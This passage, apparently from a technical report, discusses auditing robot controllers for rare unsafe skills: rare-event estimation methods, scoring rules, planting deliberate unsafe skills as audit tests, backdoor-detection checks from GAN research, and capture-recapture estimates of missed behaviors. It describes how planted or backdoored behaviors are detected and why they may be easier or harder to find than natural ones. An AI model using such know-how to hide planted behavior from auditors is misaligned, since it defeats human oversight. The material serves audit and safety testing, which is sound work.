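Parulekar and Liu used this score to compare four methods on language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular rare word or symbol after random input. Earlier researchers had measured the actual frequencies, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

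When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, a form of multilevel splitting applied to the model's internal activity did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for best on the two-layer model. Its closest competitor recombines pieces of internal activity as if they were independent, and it tends to overestimate. When underestimates were penalized more heavily (α = 2), this competitor came out ahead because its tendency to overestimate helped it avoid the largest penalties. A developer who mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer a method that tends to overestimate, even if it is less accurate overall. Two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events.

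The auditors should agree before the test on how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake, because people adapt to how they are scored. In one TrojAI round, the score heavily penalized confident mistakes. A team got the best result with a program that gave every network a suspicion level of either 0 or 0.92. Another of its programs separated altered networks from clean ones better but scored worse.

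Establishing a known answer by brute force takes a very large number of samples when the event is rare. If the probability is one in a billion, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples, so the "known" answer has an error of about 48%. That many ten-second robot rollouts would amount to more than 1,300 years of simulated movement. Planted skills make this easier because the planting team chooses how much of the latent space each one occupies. If a planted skill's region covers a millionth of the space and 90% of test rollouts inside it are unsafe, that skill contributes 0.9 in a million to the unsafe-skill probability. The total may still be higher if the controller has other unsafe skills or the planted behavior has spread beyond its region.

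### What can make a planted test misleading

Planted skills may be easier to find than accidental ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 language models that had each received extra training for a narrow purpose. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after that training revealed the purpose, even on seemingly unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their planted behaviors may be easier to find for the same reason. The team planting robot skills should therefore keep training the ordinary skills alongside the planted ones and withhold the controller's earlier version from the auditors.

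Planting behavior in a latent space has a precedent in image generators. *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) considers generators that produce a hidden output only for latents from a secret distribution. Among other checks, it suggests looking for unusually large bias values and for neurons that stay inactive under ordinary latents. Auditors could use such checks to find a skill planted by a saboteur without running it, but the checks would probably not help with an accidental skill that uses the same neurons as ordinary walking.

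Testing with planted falls can also underestimate how well an audit finds natural ones. A controller that falls under one latent by accident probably wobbles under nearby ones, so a planted fall without that wobble may be harder to find.

To estimate how many accidental skills an audit misses, two teams can audit the same controller independently. Suppose one team finds 30 kinds of unsafe behavior, the other finds 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, which suggests that it found about half of all the kinds that exist, and that the total is about 40. Together the teams found 35, so about five remain undiscovered. The number missed is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the behaviors that are easy to find.

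A test in simulation also can't show whether auditors would catch dangers that exist only on hardware, such as the instability that Li and colleagues saw on the real G1 when they trained BFM-Zero without its penalties. The planting team can partly imitate this gap between simulation and hardware by planting skills that cause a fall only in a more detailed simulator than the one the auditors use. On a real robot, the team can plant harmless stand-ins, such as skills that raise the left arm instead of causing a fall, and ask the auditors to find them. This would test the auditors' sampling and search on hardware without damaging the robot, but not their ability to recognize a danger that nobody has described to them.
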